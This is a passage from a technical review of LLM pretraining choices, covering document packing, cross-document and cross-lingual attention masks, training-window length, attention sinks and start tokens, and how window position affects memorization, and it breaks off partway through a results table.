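Much of the gain from packing two articles into each sequence depended on attention between them. With 64 sequences per training step, Gemma answered 60.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly without packing and 65.7% with it. Blocking attention between the articles lowered accuracy to 60.3%, removing almost all of the gain. With 32 sequences per step, accuracy was 58.6% without packing and 63.7% with it, and blocking attention lowered it to 61.2%, removing only about half of the gain. Each figure comes from a single run, so the remaining 2.6-point gain could be due to chance.

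The articles also had to be packed in new combinations for each pass. When the same two always appeared together in the same order, Gemma's accuracy fell to 57.0%, below the 58.6% without packing, and hallucinated recall rose from 15.5% to 32.9%. A model that always reads an article after the same other article may learn to recall it only in that context. Keeping the pairs but shuffling their order raised accuracy to 61.2%. In ordinary pretraining, a model may see most documents only once or a few times, so there is little chance to vary which documents they are packed with.

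Packing also increased the amount of training needed. At 32 sequences per step, with one article per sequence, Gemma had to process 1.6 million articles, counting repeats, before its loss stopped improving. It needed 1.9 million with two articles per sequence, 2.8 million with four and 5.5 million with eight. The packed models therefore trained on each article more times, which could explain some of their better recall. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained with eight articles per sequence repeated the articles most often and hallucinated more than those trained with two.

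Prato and colleagues' results do not support random packing, because the study never packed unrelated articles together. Every group came from the list for a single question, so its articles were related by design. This grouping may even have helped the model on the test. The lists probably included those for the test questions, since the model had to be trained on their articles beforehand, so packing could have taught it which articles belong together for a question it would later have to answer. In ordinary pretraining, developers don't know the future questions, so they would have to guess which documents a user will want to combine.

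### Documents in different languages

Allowing attention between documents might also help multilingual models apply what they learn in English to languages with less text. Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) calls its version cross-lingual document attention. The pipeline packs documents in at least two languages, such as English and Korean, into the same sequence, and the attention mask lets tokens attend across the boundary between languages.

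Only about a tenth of the 2 trillion training tokens for Trillion Labs' model were multilingual text. Of the questions it answered correctly in English, it also answered 77.5% correctly in Korean, compared with 67.7% for Llama 3.1 and 77.4% for Qwen 2.5, which trained on far more text. However, Trillion Labs also filtered its data carefully and reported no comparison with cross-language attention turned off, so the result can't show whether the mask helped.

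Trillion's pipeline selects adjacent documents by language rather than subject, so an English sports report could precede a Korean recipe. *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training* (2025) proposes joining documents on related subjects instead, with English text as context for the other language.

In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (October 2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test by placing each document next to its own translation, the closest possible relation between documents in two languages. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens of English and French, or English and Swahili. For each language pair, they trained one model with translations side by side and another with the same documents in random order. Both models allowed attention across documents.

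Putting translations together didn't reliably improve general language understanding. For English and French, the average scores of the model trained on translation pairs and the model trained in random order never differed by more than 1.64 points, and neither model stayed ahead. Translation quality was erratic. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, the model trained on pairs scored 0.2 after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion, while the model trained in random order scored 17.8 and 19.3.

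Huang and colleagues found a likely reason. The model trained on pairs made better use of a matching passage in the other language, but was worse at predicting text in one language without such help. Most tests supply text in only one language. Related packing may cause a similar problem within a single language, because a model that usually has a helpful document in its context is trained less on predicting text without one.

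Using 100 billion tokens of paired training and then 20 billion in random order worked much better for translation, with a BLEU score of 34.0. The general understanding score was 47.8%, almost the same as the 47.7% with random order throughout. Part of the translation gain may come from changes in the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. The researchers raised it at the start of the second stage and then gradually lowered it, while the single-method runs had no such restart. Reversing the stages also improved translation in English and French, as one would expect if the restart helped, but by much less, to 22.3.

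### Do these results contradict the case for masking?

Related packing and masking address the same problem in different ways, and most experiments compare only one of them with random packing. Shi et al. and Staniszewski et al. compared attention to related text with attention to unrelated text. The evidence for masking comes mainly from comparing attention to unrelated text with no attention across documents. These results are compatible, since unrelated text could do harm while related text helps.

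In medical records, for example, masking makes sense but packing related records together has little to offer, because one patient's history rarely helps predict another's. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, trained models with about 50 million parameters on hospital records, written as sequences of events such as diagnoses and laboratory results. Half of the patients had fewer than 338 tokens of history, so a 2,048-token window often held several patients.

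The models predicted events such as death in hospital or admission to intensive care. Blocking attention between patients raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.420 to 0.430. Average scores on three other measures also rose slightly. With five training runs per method, the standard deviation of F1 was about 0.016, so this benefit is uncertain.

A different method did better, with an F1 of 0.459. It sorts patients by the length of their records and blocks attention between them. The sorting resembles related packing, but the blocking keeps a patient's neighbors from providing context. Placidi and colleagues sorted the records to give patients with short histories more weight in training without padding the sequences. The improvement is evidence for changing how often the model trains on each patient, and has no bearing on whether related neighbors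 help.

Direct evidence on related text is limited. Prato and colleagues found that allowing attention between related documents helped, but they tested this on articles they had grouped for particular questions.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, masking did better than retrieved packing on most measures, so much of the benefit that Shi and colleagues found might come from removing unrelated text from the context, which masking also does. But Zhao and colleagues chose neighbors from a small buffer, while Shi and colleagues chose from millions of documents and removed near-duplicates, so closer matches might have changed Zhao and colleagues' result.

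To choose between packing related documents and masking attention between documents for general pretraining, researchers would have to train three models on the same deduplicated documents, cut at the same places. The first would pack random documents together and allow attention across them, the second would do the same with close matches from the whole corpus, and the third would block attention between documents. Each method would need several training runs, and the tests would need to include questions about a single text, questions that combine several texts, and questions answered from memory. A fourth model could allow attention only between closely related documents, which might keep the benefit on questions like those in HotpotQA without letting the model attend to unrelated text.

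## Long-range dependencies and the length of the training window

Packing and masking affect which text inside a training sequence a model can use, but it can't use text outside the sequence. Suppose a detective novel mentions a torn glove at token 10,000 and explains it at token 60,000. If the training window is 8,192 tokens, the first mention is outside the context when the model learns to predict the explanation, so training never directly teaches it to use text from that far back. The model may still learn to use earlier text over shorter distances and apply the same skill to longer ones.

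Splitting a book into training windows affects most of its long-range connections. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* puts *Moby-Dick* at about 283,000 tokens, so an 8,192-token window splits it into 35 pieces.

### Counting pairs of tokens

A longer window gives a model more training on long-range dependencies only if the documents are long enough to use it. A document of m tokens has m − d pairs of tokens d positions apart, or none if d is at least m. The table compares two sequences of 2,048 tokens. The first is a single document. The second contains four documents of 500 tokens and a 48-token piece of a fifth, with intra-document masking.

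| Distance between two tokens | Pairs, one long document | Pairs, masked short documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 2,043 |
| 100 | 1,948 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 1,648 | 400 |
| 500 | 1,548 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 48 | 0 |

Under causal masking, the short documents would give the same pair counts as the long one. But every pair of tokens 500 or more apart would span two different documents. If those documents are unrelated, such pairs mainly teach the model to ignore distant text.

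Lengthening the training window helps long documents most. When an 8,192-token document is split across four 2,048-token windows, those windows contain 192 pairs of tokens exactly 2,000 positions apart. A single 8,192-token window contains 6,192 such pairs, about 32 times as many. Packed 500-token documents provide none with either window length if attention is masked between documents.

### Position frequency and effective context

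Many models use much less context than they were built to handle. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a major reason is that training data contains too few pairs of tokens that are far apart. Even if one document filled every 2,048-token window, only 25% of pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart, and only 6% would be at least 1,536 apart. In SlimPajama, which has many shorter documents, they found that these shares were below 20% and 5%, respectively.

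Researchers trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a 2,048-token window and the other with a 4,096-token window. After every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded what they called the effective context length, the length of the longest text in which the model could reliably find at least two of the numbers.

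The model with the longer window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. Each model had trained on about 100 billion pairs at a distance of 1,280 tokens by the time its effective length reached 1,280. This match supports the argument, but it comes from only two models.

A change that needed no further training gives stronger evidence. In models with rotary position embeddings, An and colleagues replaced the largest distances between tokens with smaller ones that were more common in training, while keeping the true distances for nearby tokens. In a toy window of nine tokens, for example, the model treats a token eight positions back as if it were five positions back. Scores on the hidden-number test rose by an average of 18 points across seven models. On two broader long-context tests, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2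 72B gained more than 10 points. These models could apparently already use distant text, but performed poorly at distances that were rare in training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument mathematically, with a bound on how much attention to a position can change when that position is rare in training. It adds no experiment. The bound doesn't establish how much training a model needs at rare positions, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, and what it learns at short distances may carry over to longer ones.

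### The puzzle of shorter windows

In the SkyLadder study, models trained with shorter windows did better on common tests, even though longer windows cut fewer documents and contain more long-distance pairs. Zhu and colleagues pretrained models with 120 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters, using windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Each model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with the same number of tokens per step and the same learning-rate schedule.

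The advantage, averaged over nine tests of commonsense and knowledge, generally held at every model size and with random packing, related packing and intra-document masking. It remained when the researchers removed the position embeddings, so extra practice at short distances can't fully explain it.

In later runs with 1-billion-parameter models on a cleaner corpus, the average score with causal masking fell from 52.5% to 50.7% when the window grew from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. With intra-document masking, it fell only from 54.3% to 54.0%. The smaller drop makes sense because most web pages fit in either window, so with this mask the model gets the same context for those pages in both. Models trained on Python code with causal masking solved 22.0% of HumanEval problems on one attempt at the shorter window and 17.7% at the longer one.

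Most of these tests have short prompts, so they don't measure the ability that training with a long window is meant to develop. The perplexity comparison also limited every model to 512 tokens of context. In Ding and colleagues' reading comprehension results, by contrast, the concatenate-then-split model's SQuAD score rose with the longer window. The two studies are compatible if long windows help a model use a passage but leave it less practiced at short tasks.

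The growing window that Zhu and colleagues propose is a change to the mask. The sequences stay the same length throughout, but the mask divides them into blocks of w tokens, and each token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own block. At training step t, the block length is

$$w(t)=\min(w_e,\; w_s+\lfloor \alpha t\rfloor),$$

where $w_s$ is the starting length, $w_e$ is the final length and α is the growth per step. In the main experiments, which started at 32 tokens, the window grew by one token every eight steps. The researchers recommend starting at 8 tokens and spending about 60% of training on the growth phase.

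This schedule beat a constant 8,192-token window in the 1-billion-parameter models described earlier. It also raised the scores of 3-billion-parameter models from 57.0% to 60.5% on common tests and from 15.8% to 19.3% on long-context tests. The 1-billion-parameter models trained 13% faster at 8,192 tokens and 22% faster at 32,768, because short blocks leave fewer pairs of tokens to process.

The schedule cuts almost every document at the start of training, splitting a 500-token page into at least 16 blocks. The good final scores suggest that early cuts do little lasting harm if the model later trains on longer contexts. However, the study didn't measure undefined names or faithfulness to a passage, two areas where Ding and colleagues had found some of the clearest benefits of avoiding cuts.

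Zhu and colleagues suggest that the growing window may have improved scores because the model's attention was more concentrated on useful text. With the growing window, attention was less spread out, and the attention sink at the first token developed later and remained weaker. The study didn't test whether these patterns caused the better scores.

### Grouping sequences by length

*Dataset Decomposition* describes another way to start with short contexts. Each training step uses pieces of a single length, and steps with shorter pieces use more of them, so the number of tokens per step stays the same.

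The researchers first trained 1-billion-parameter models, each on sequences of a single length, using about 17 billion tokens. Scores on commonsense, language understanding and world knowledge rose with sequence length up to a point and then fell, while reading comprehension kept improving with longer sequences. Accuracy at finding an answer among several documents was near zero unless the training sequences were longer than the prompt. The models may have been unable to handle positions they had not seen in training, so this result doesn't show that they had failed to learn to search.

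Training on a mixture of lengths avoided most of this trade-off. The models in the next table each trained on 103 billion tokens.

| Sequence lengths in training | Ordinary tests | Questions over 10, 20 or 30 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 only | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| 256 to 2,048, equal shares | 53.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,024 to 8,192, equal shares | 54.0% | 22.1% |
| 64 to 8,192, close to natural shares | 54.0% | 21.9% |

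Adding long sequences greatly improved the multi-document score without lowering the average on ordinary tests. The results also support starting with shorter sequences, since a schedule that strongly favored them at first scored 54.1% on ordinary tests, compared with 50.3% for the reverse order. The best schedules cycled several times from short to long, so the model trained on long sequences earlier too, not only at the end, when the learning rate was low.

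Compared with best-fit packing and masking, the full method raised the average on ordinary tests from 52.7% to 54.4% and reduced the time per training step from 304 to 244 milliseconds. However, it changed the mix of training data as well as where documents were cut. It left out pieces shorter than 256 tokens and gave equal weight to six lengths from 256 to 8,192 tokens. Without the short-to-long order, the average was 53.8%, so the order accounts for only about a third of the gain.

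Zhu and colleagues object that grouping by length also groups by subject, since long texts are often books. In *ModernELECTRA*, for example, legal text, research papers, PDFs and books dominate the longest training stage. To keep long documents from appearing only there, the pipeline splits some into chunks for the shorter stages once the longer stage has enough text.

*Dataset Decomposition* tested the effects of sequence length and content separately by cutting 8,192-token sequences into eight pieces and shuffling them. A model trained on the pieces averaged 2.6 points higher on ordinary tests than one trained on the uncut sequences, although the text was the same. Training on sequences that were naturally 1,024 tokens long raised the average by another 0.9 points. About three quarters of the total difference therefore came from length and the rest from content. The gain from cutting is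 hard to explain if cutting always harms a model.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the two methods. On common tests, Dataset Decomposition scored 53.9% with one cycle and 54.5% with eight, while masking scored 54.3% alone and 54.8% with a growing window. The gain from repeating the cycle fits their objection, because repetition brings the different kinds of text back throughout training. But the differences are small, and each score appears to come from one run.

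### Current recipes for long-context extension

*Olmo 3* reports that long-context extension used about 100 billion tokens for SmolLM3, 123 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 800 billion for Llama 3.1. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a model whose training window jumped from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens for the last 3 billion tokens of training scored 2.7% on long-context tests, compared with 13.5% for a model whose window grew gradually. That extension used far fewer tokens than most current recipes do, so the result is weak evidence about them.

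Olmo 3's developers used concatenate-then-split during the main stages of training. When they extended the window to 65,536 tokens and turned on the mask, they also switched to best-fit packing. With a window of that length, concatenate-then-split has a 76% chance of unnecessarily cutting a 50,000-token paper, but less than a 1% chance of doing so to a 500-token web page. Best-fit packing can therefore help much more when the training data includes documents that nearly fill the window.

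The developers compared best-fit packing with concatenate-then-split on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks. They chart the results and describe the improvement from best-fit packing as substantial, particularly for longer texts. Their charts of the recipe's main components include no comparison with and without the mask.

The data mixture limits how much training on long-range dependencies this stage provides. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 66% of the 50 billion tokens came from the previous stage's data, whose documents averaged about 420 tokens. The rest came from scientific PDFs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, some with added questions about their content. Documents of at least 32,000 tokens made up about 26% of the total, and with the mask on, almost all token pairs more than 32,000 tokens apart must have come from them. The developers kept this much short text to protect other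 abilities. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, reversing the proportions lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the mixture they chose.

Few documents are long enough to fill a long training window. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, median document length ranges from 244 to 614 tokens across seven well-known corpora made mostly or entirely of web text, but is 77,297 tokens in a collection of books. Over half of those books would have to be truncated even with a 65,536-token window.

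The main measure in that study, clean-window survival, is the share of non-overlapping windows of a given length that contain no structural markup, such as heading symbols or list bullets. It excludes documents shorter than the window and doesn't measure how many documents stay whole. At 8,192 tokens, survival was 0.889 in C4, a web corpus, and 0.153 in scientific PDFs from the collection used to extend Olmo 3, though a second measurement of the PDFs gave 0.271.

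Removing headings from training text might teach a model to make more use of distant context, because it would have more need to work out from earlier text where a new part begins. In five existing models, deleting chapter headings made the following prose harder to predict, but removing only the heading symbols made no measurable difference. These models were already trained, so the tests can't show whether training on text without headings would improve the use of distant context.

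Some long documents are also incomplete before training begins, and packing cannot restore their missing text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, used to store only the first megabyte of each file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that this limit had truncated 23% of the documents in a corpus of web PDFs, and that the full versions of those documents held 63% of the corpus's text. The archive raised its limit to five megabytes in March 2025, but the new limit would still truncate documents holding 30% of the text.

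### Architecture and choice of documents

After extension, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 on RULER at 65,000 tokens, compared with 86.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Packing alone can't explain the gap, because the models also differ in data, training length and design. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues isolated the effect of design in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026). They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. Pretraining used 140 billion tokens per model, and extension used 10 billion.

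They varied four choices:

- whether the model rescales queries and keys before comparing them
- whether attention heads share keys and values
- whether some layers attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens
- whether the pretraining window is 4,096 or 8,192 tokens

On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, the designs scored between 29.9 and 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. Combining several of the design choices lowered scores the most. Limiting attention in some layers to nearby tokens lowered the score by only about one point in a model whose heads didn't share keys and values, but by nine points on average in models whose heads did. After 50 billion tokens of context-extension training, the worst design still scored below a Llama-style design that had only 1 billion.

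Pretraining at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 lowered scores by only one or two points. The shorter window provides no training on dependencies longer than 4,095 tokens and cuts documents more often, so this small loss suggests that a later extension stage can provide much of the missing training. Bertsch and colleagues also found that models with stronger attention sinks tended to do better on long texts, which makes it less likely that SkyLadder's weaker sinks explain its gains.

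The choice of training documents also affects long-context performance. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen2.5-3B's context window to 128,000 tokens with 6 billion tokens of training. They compared training on sequences packed from multiple documents with training on sequences from single documents of at least 128,000 tokens. When tested at 128,000 tokens, the model trained on the naturally long documents scored about 2.5 points higher on HELMET and 3.3 points higher on RULER. The difference was small at 8,000 tokens.

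They then selected the naturally long documents that had more long-range dependencies. A scoring model predicted each token twice, once with a long context and once with a short one. A token counted as key if the longer context made it much more predictable and its probability was high enough. Keeping only documents in which more than 5% of the scored tokens were key raised HELMET from 51.1 to 55.6 and RULER from 78.0 to 81.3, averaged over three training runs. Every document was long enough to fill the window, so the gain came from the choice of text, not from additional long-distance pairs.

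Most of the improvement was in finding information. The score on HELMET's recall tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 62.8 to 83.5, while scores on questions about long documents changed by about one point at most. Selecting documents by general quality or by a language model's judgment did no better than selecting them at random.

Olmo 3's developers had tried filtering by the same key tokens and found no benefit over filtering by how well the text compresses. They had discarded only the documents with the fewest or least widely spread key tokens, or those at both extremes. Jia and colleagues also found little difference between the two kinds of filter when they kept the middle 60% of documents, but a stricter threshold that kept the documents richest in key tokens worked much better.

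### Overlapping windows and carried state

A pipeline can restore some of the context lost at a cut by overlapping its windows. If each window of L tokens starts halfway through the previous one, any two tokens up to L/2 apart always share a window. At L = 2,048, tokens 1,500 apart share a window 54% of the time, compared with 27% without overlap. After the first window, the pipeline can use the repeated half only as context and compute the loss on the new half, where every token has at least L/2 earlier tokens available.

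Overlapping the windows takes about twice as much computation per new token, and training still includes no dependencies longer than the window. Overlap also brought almost no benefit in the Qwen3-Coder-Next comparison, where the window was already 262,144 tokens.

A model could use text from further back if it carried information from one window to the next. Transformer-XL (2019) saved the hidden states from one segment of text and attended to them when processing the next. Training didn't backpropagate through the saved states, so the model got no direct feedback on what to store.

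Recurrent models carry information forward by design. In the state space models that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, a state $h_t$ summarizes all the text so far. At each token $x_t$, the model updates it and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t.$$

Training a recurrent model normally starts each sequence with an empty state, as if nothing came before it. Some recurrent models then do badly on texts longer than their training window, even though they can process such texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that this happens because longer texts produce states unlike any that occurred in training.

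In one experiment, researchers continued training Mamba-2 models, which had a 2,048-token window, with different starting states. In one version, each chunk of a long text started with the final state of the previous chunk. In another, it started with the final state of an unrelated text. After only 100 training steps, models from both versions could process 32,000 tokens without the usual rise in perplexity, and they performed about equally well. The benefit therefore came mainly from practice with realistic states, not from the earlier content of the same document. Using an unrelated state is also simpler because the pipeline can still shuffle its sequences, while carrying over a document's own state requires processing the chunks in order.

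Some models could then use information from far beyond their training window. In another test, a 780-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on 2,048-token sequences, with starting states drawn from noise that resembled real states. It found a five-digit number in texts of 256,000 tokens every time, which shows that a model can learn to retain a simple fact over distances much longer than its training sequences. Transformers have no single state that must hold all earlier text, so this training method doesn't apply to them without changes to their design.

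## Position in the window, start tokens and memorization

Cutting a stream of documents into windows also determines which token comes first in each training sequence. With concatenate-then-split, it can be almost any token, such as the first word of a web page, a word in the middle of a sentence or a boundary token. This matters because language models direct much of their attention to the first token and reproduce memorized text most readily from the start of a window.

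### Attention sinks

Attention weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token helps with the prediction. Trained models usually put the surplus weight on one token, most often the first, regardless of its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks".

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count an attention head as having a sink at the first token if the average weight on that token is above 0.3:

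$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1} > 0.3.$$

Here T is the length of the text and $a_{i1}$ is the weight that token i gives to the first token. The sink rate is the share of the model's heads that pass this test.

Attending to a sink changes very little, because the sink's value vector (the numbers the model mixes in from that position) is small. A head can therefore attend to the sink when it should have almost no effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise.

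Barbero and colleagues argue that models need attention sinks because attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens hard to tell apart. In their experiment, changing one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best" affected the other tokens' representations much more without the start token. By this argument, sinks should be stronger in larger models and after training with longer windows. In 120-million-parameter models, sinks were almost absent with a 128-token window and common with longer ones. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

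### Which token becomes the sink

Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, packed into sequences of 2,048. An attention sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and by the end 18% of heads had one on the first token. When the researchers replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, that share rose to 27%, so the sink does not depend on the token's meaning.

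Changes to the training data could also move the sink. It shifted to the second position when the first two positions both held random tokens, and it formed at the second or third position when that position always held the same token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that a fixed token became the sink only if it was near the start of the sequence. When the fixed token was beyond about 16 tokens, the first token was the sink again.

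Llama 2 shows that the order of steps in a pipeline can matter. According to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, the model's developers added start tokens before cutting the text into sequences, so the first token of each sequence was mostly random. The paper suggests that models trained this way use several initial tokens as attention sinks because they lack a consistent first token. In tests that discarded old text to process very long streams, keeping the first four tokens restored performance, but keeping only one or two did not fully restore it.

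The paper proposes beginning every training sequence with the same learned token to fix this. In Gu and colleagues' small models, 74% of heads then had an attention sink on that token, and none had one on the first real token. The loss barely changed, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 without it.

### Barbero and colleagues' packing experiment

Barbero and colleagues tested how packing, masks and start tokens together affect the attention sink. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with a 2,048-token window. Some models had no separate start token, some had one before each document, and others had one fixed at the beginning of every window. In the fixed arrangement, every token could attend to the start token even when a mask separated the documents.

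They then measured the sink rate and the loss on 100 held-out texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

| Mask in training | Start token in training | Test prompt | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | Boundary token, then text | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Causal | None | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Causal | First in every window | Start token, then text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Causal | First in every window | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
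| Intra-document | None | Text only | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | Start token, then text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | Text only | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | First in every window | Start token, then text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | First in every window | Text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

When a model was trained without a fixed start token, the first ordinary token became the attention sink. A model trained with a start token came to depend on it, and removing the token at test time eliminated the sink and raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Models can do without a start token if they are trained that way, since the loss was practically the same without one in training. The model trained with a fixed start token had never learned to make predictions without it, so such a model needs that token in every prompt.

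Putting a start token before each document caused no such dependence. When the token was missing, the sink weakened but the loss rose by only 0.01. This may be because of truncation. When a document is cut, the next window begins without a start token, so the model trains on windows that open with and without one.

The sink rate with intra-document masking and no start token was only 28%, possibly because this mask shortens contexts, but Barbero and colleagues did not test that explanation. All the models were small, and each arrangement had one training run.

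Judging by these sink rates, a large part of the attention that Zhao and colleagues counted as distraction may have gone to a sink. If 65% of heads put at least 30% of their attention on the first token, that token gets at least about 20% of all attention. Zhao and colleagues measured 45–52% distraction, though in different models.

### The start token and the first position

A start token at the beginning of the window differs from other tokens in both its identity and its position. Three studies from 2026 separate the effects of the two in existing models.

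Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped the start token with the token at position 16. In Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads then had an attention sink at position 16, but 92% still had one at the first position, which now held an ordinary token. This suggests that both the start token and the first position can produce a sink. In Mistral 7B the sink mostly followed the start token: 64% of heads had one at position 16 and 17% at the first position.

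Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the start token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention sink formed again on the first ordinary token within two layers, and from the third layer on the sink rate was about 95% with or without the start token. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 87% to 2%.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent ones, so later tokens can't attend to the first. But Gu and colleagues trained small models this way, and a sink still formed on the first token for all the tokens that could attend to it. Mistral may have learned to rely on its start token for another reason, such as how its developers packed their data. But it doesn't behave quite like Barbero and colleagues' models with a fixed start token. Mistral's loss fell slightly when the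 token was missing, from 2.44 to 2.39, though this was on texts of at most 64 tokens, where excessive mixing should be less of a problem.

The first position is special because of the mask. Causal masking leaves the first token nothing to attend to except itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Every later token gets an average of several vectors, and averaging cancels out some of their differences. Peng and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of size α. If a token attends to the tokens before it, and to itself, with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output is

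$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

For the first token, the sum is 1, so the squared length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, the sum is 0.01, so with α = 0.5 the squared length is about 0.26. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern in its first layer, where the average output length is 0.87 for the first token, 0.66 eight tokens later, and 0.59 at 64 tokens after the first. Later parts of the network detect and amplify this difference.

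If this explanation is right, any token that can attend only to itself should become a sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, blocked the token at position 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to anything earlier, and that token became a sink. Kiya and colleagues did the same at position 16 in five models. The sink rate at that position rose from 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the position number of the first token had little effect in most of the models.

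Intra-document masking imposes the same condition on the first token of every document in a packed sequence, so each document should get its own sink, wherever it is in the window. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kiya and colleagues discuss packing, so this is an inference from their interventions.

Peng and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without a start token. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% with the start token and 10% without it. After 100 billion, the rates were 77% and 80%, and the average scores on six common tests were 58.1 and 58.2. Another of their models had gates that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing. Its sink rate was below 1%, yet it scored about 2 points higher than the ordinary transformer, so a sink doesn't seem to be necessary for good performance.

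Some recent designs include such gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a head with a gate no longer needs a sink, because the gate can shut off the head's output. Therefore, results about sinks in Llama-style models may not apply to models with gated attention.

### Memorized text at the start of a window

The start of a window also affects how easily a model reproduces its training text. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. About 98% of the data was educational web text, and the rest was passages from public-domain books, which stood in for copyrighted works.

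Each passage followed a start token and filled a whole 8,192-token window. The researchers divided the passages into groups of 500 and repeated each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. After training, they gave the model part of a passage and had it continue by always choosing the most likely next token. They scored the output's overlap with the true continuation from 0 to 1, where unrelated texts score about 0.18.

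A prompt of only 50 tokens from the start of the window was often enough for a model to reproduce the text that followed. The table shows the longest continuation each model reproduced without error, and for how many of the 500 passages it did so.

| Repetitions | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2 passages) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
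| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 repetitions, the largest model could recite almost the entire window for about half of the passages.

Recall fell sharply when the prompt came from further into the passage. Xu and colleagues call this the offset effect, where the offset is the number of tokens between the start of the training window and the start of the prompt. They tested offsets of up to 2,048 tokens. At offset 0, the two smaller models did best with short prompts, and the largest did well with prompts of any length. At larger offsets, longer prompts helped, but recall never reached its level at offset 0. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one at offsets of 64 and 128, so a larger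 model doesn't necessarily overcome the effect.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models use the earliest tokens of the window as cues for retrieving the rest. When a prompt is taken from offset 128, its text moves to the front of the window and loses the 128 tokens that preceded it in training. The missing text is the more likely cause of the offset's effect, because these models use rotary position embeddings, which depend only on the distances between tokens.

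When Xu and colleagues retrained the smallest model with its start token hidden from attention, recall at offset 0 barely changed, so the start token itself is not the main cue. At an offset of 50 tokens, the retrained model's overlap score was up to 8% higher than the original's for passages with many repetitions, or about 40 more tokens of a 500-token continuation. The retrained model may have learned to rely more on nearby text, but its recall still fell as the offset grew.

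This test doesn't rule out a role for attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained without a start token uses the first ordinary token as the sink, so the retrained model probably still had one.

### Moving passages deeper into the window

The offset effect suggests that keeping sensitive text away from the start of the window could reduce memorization. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with text from randomly chosen books, with no boundary token between this text and the rest of the passage. They then prompted the models with 500 tokens from the part they had kept. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

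| Repetitions | Overlap, passage at window start | Overlap, passage after 4,000 other tokens | Perplexity, passage at window start | Perplexity, passage after 4,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 16.1 | 82.2 |
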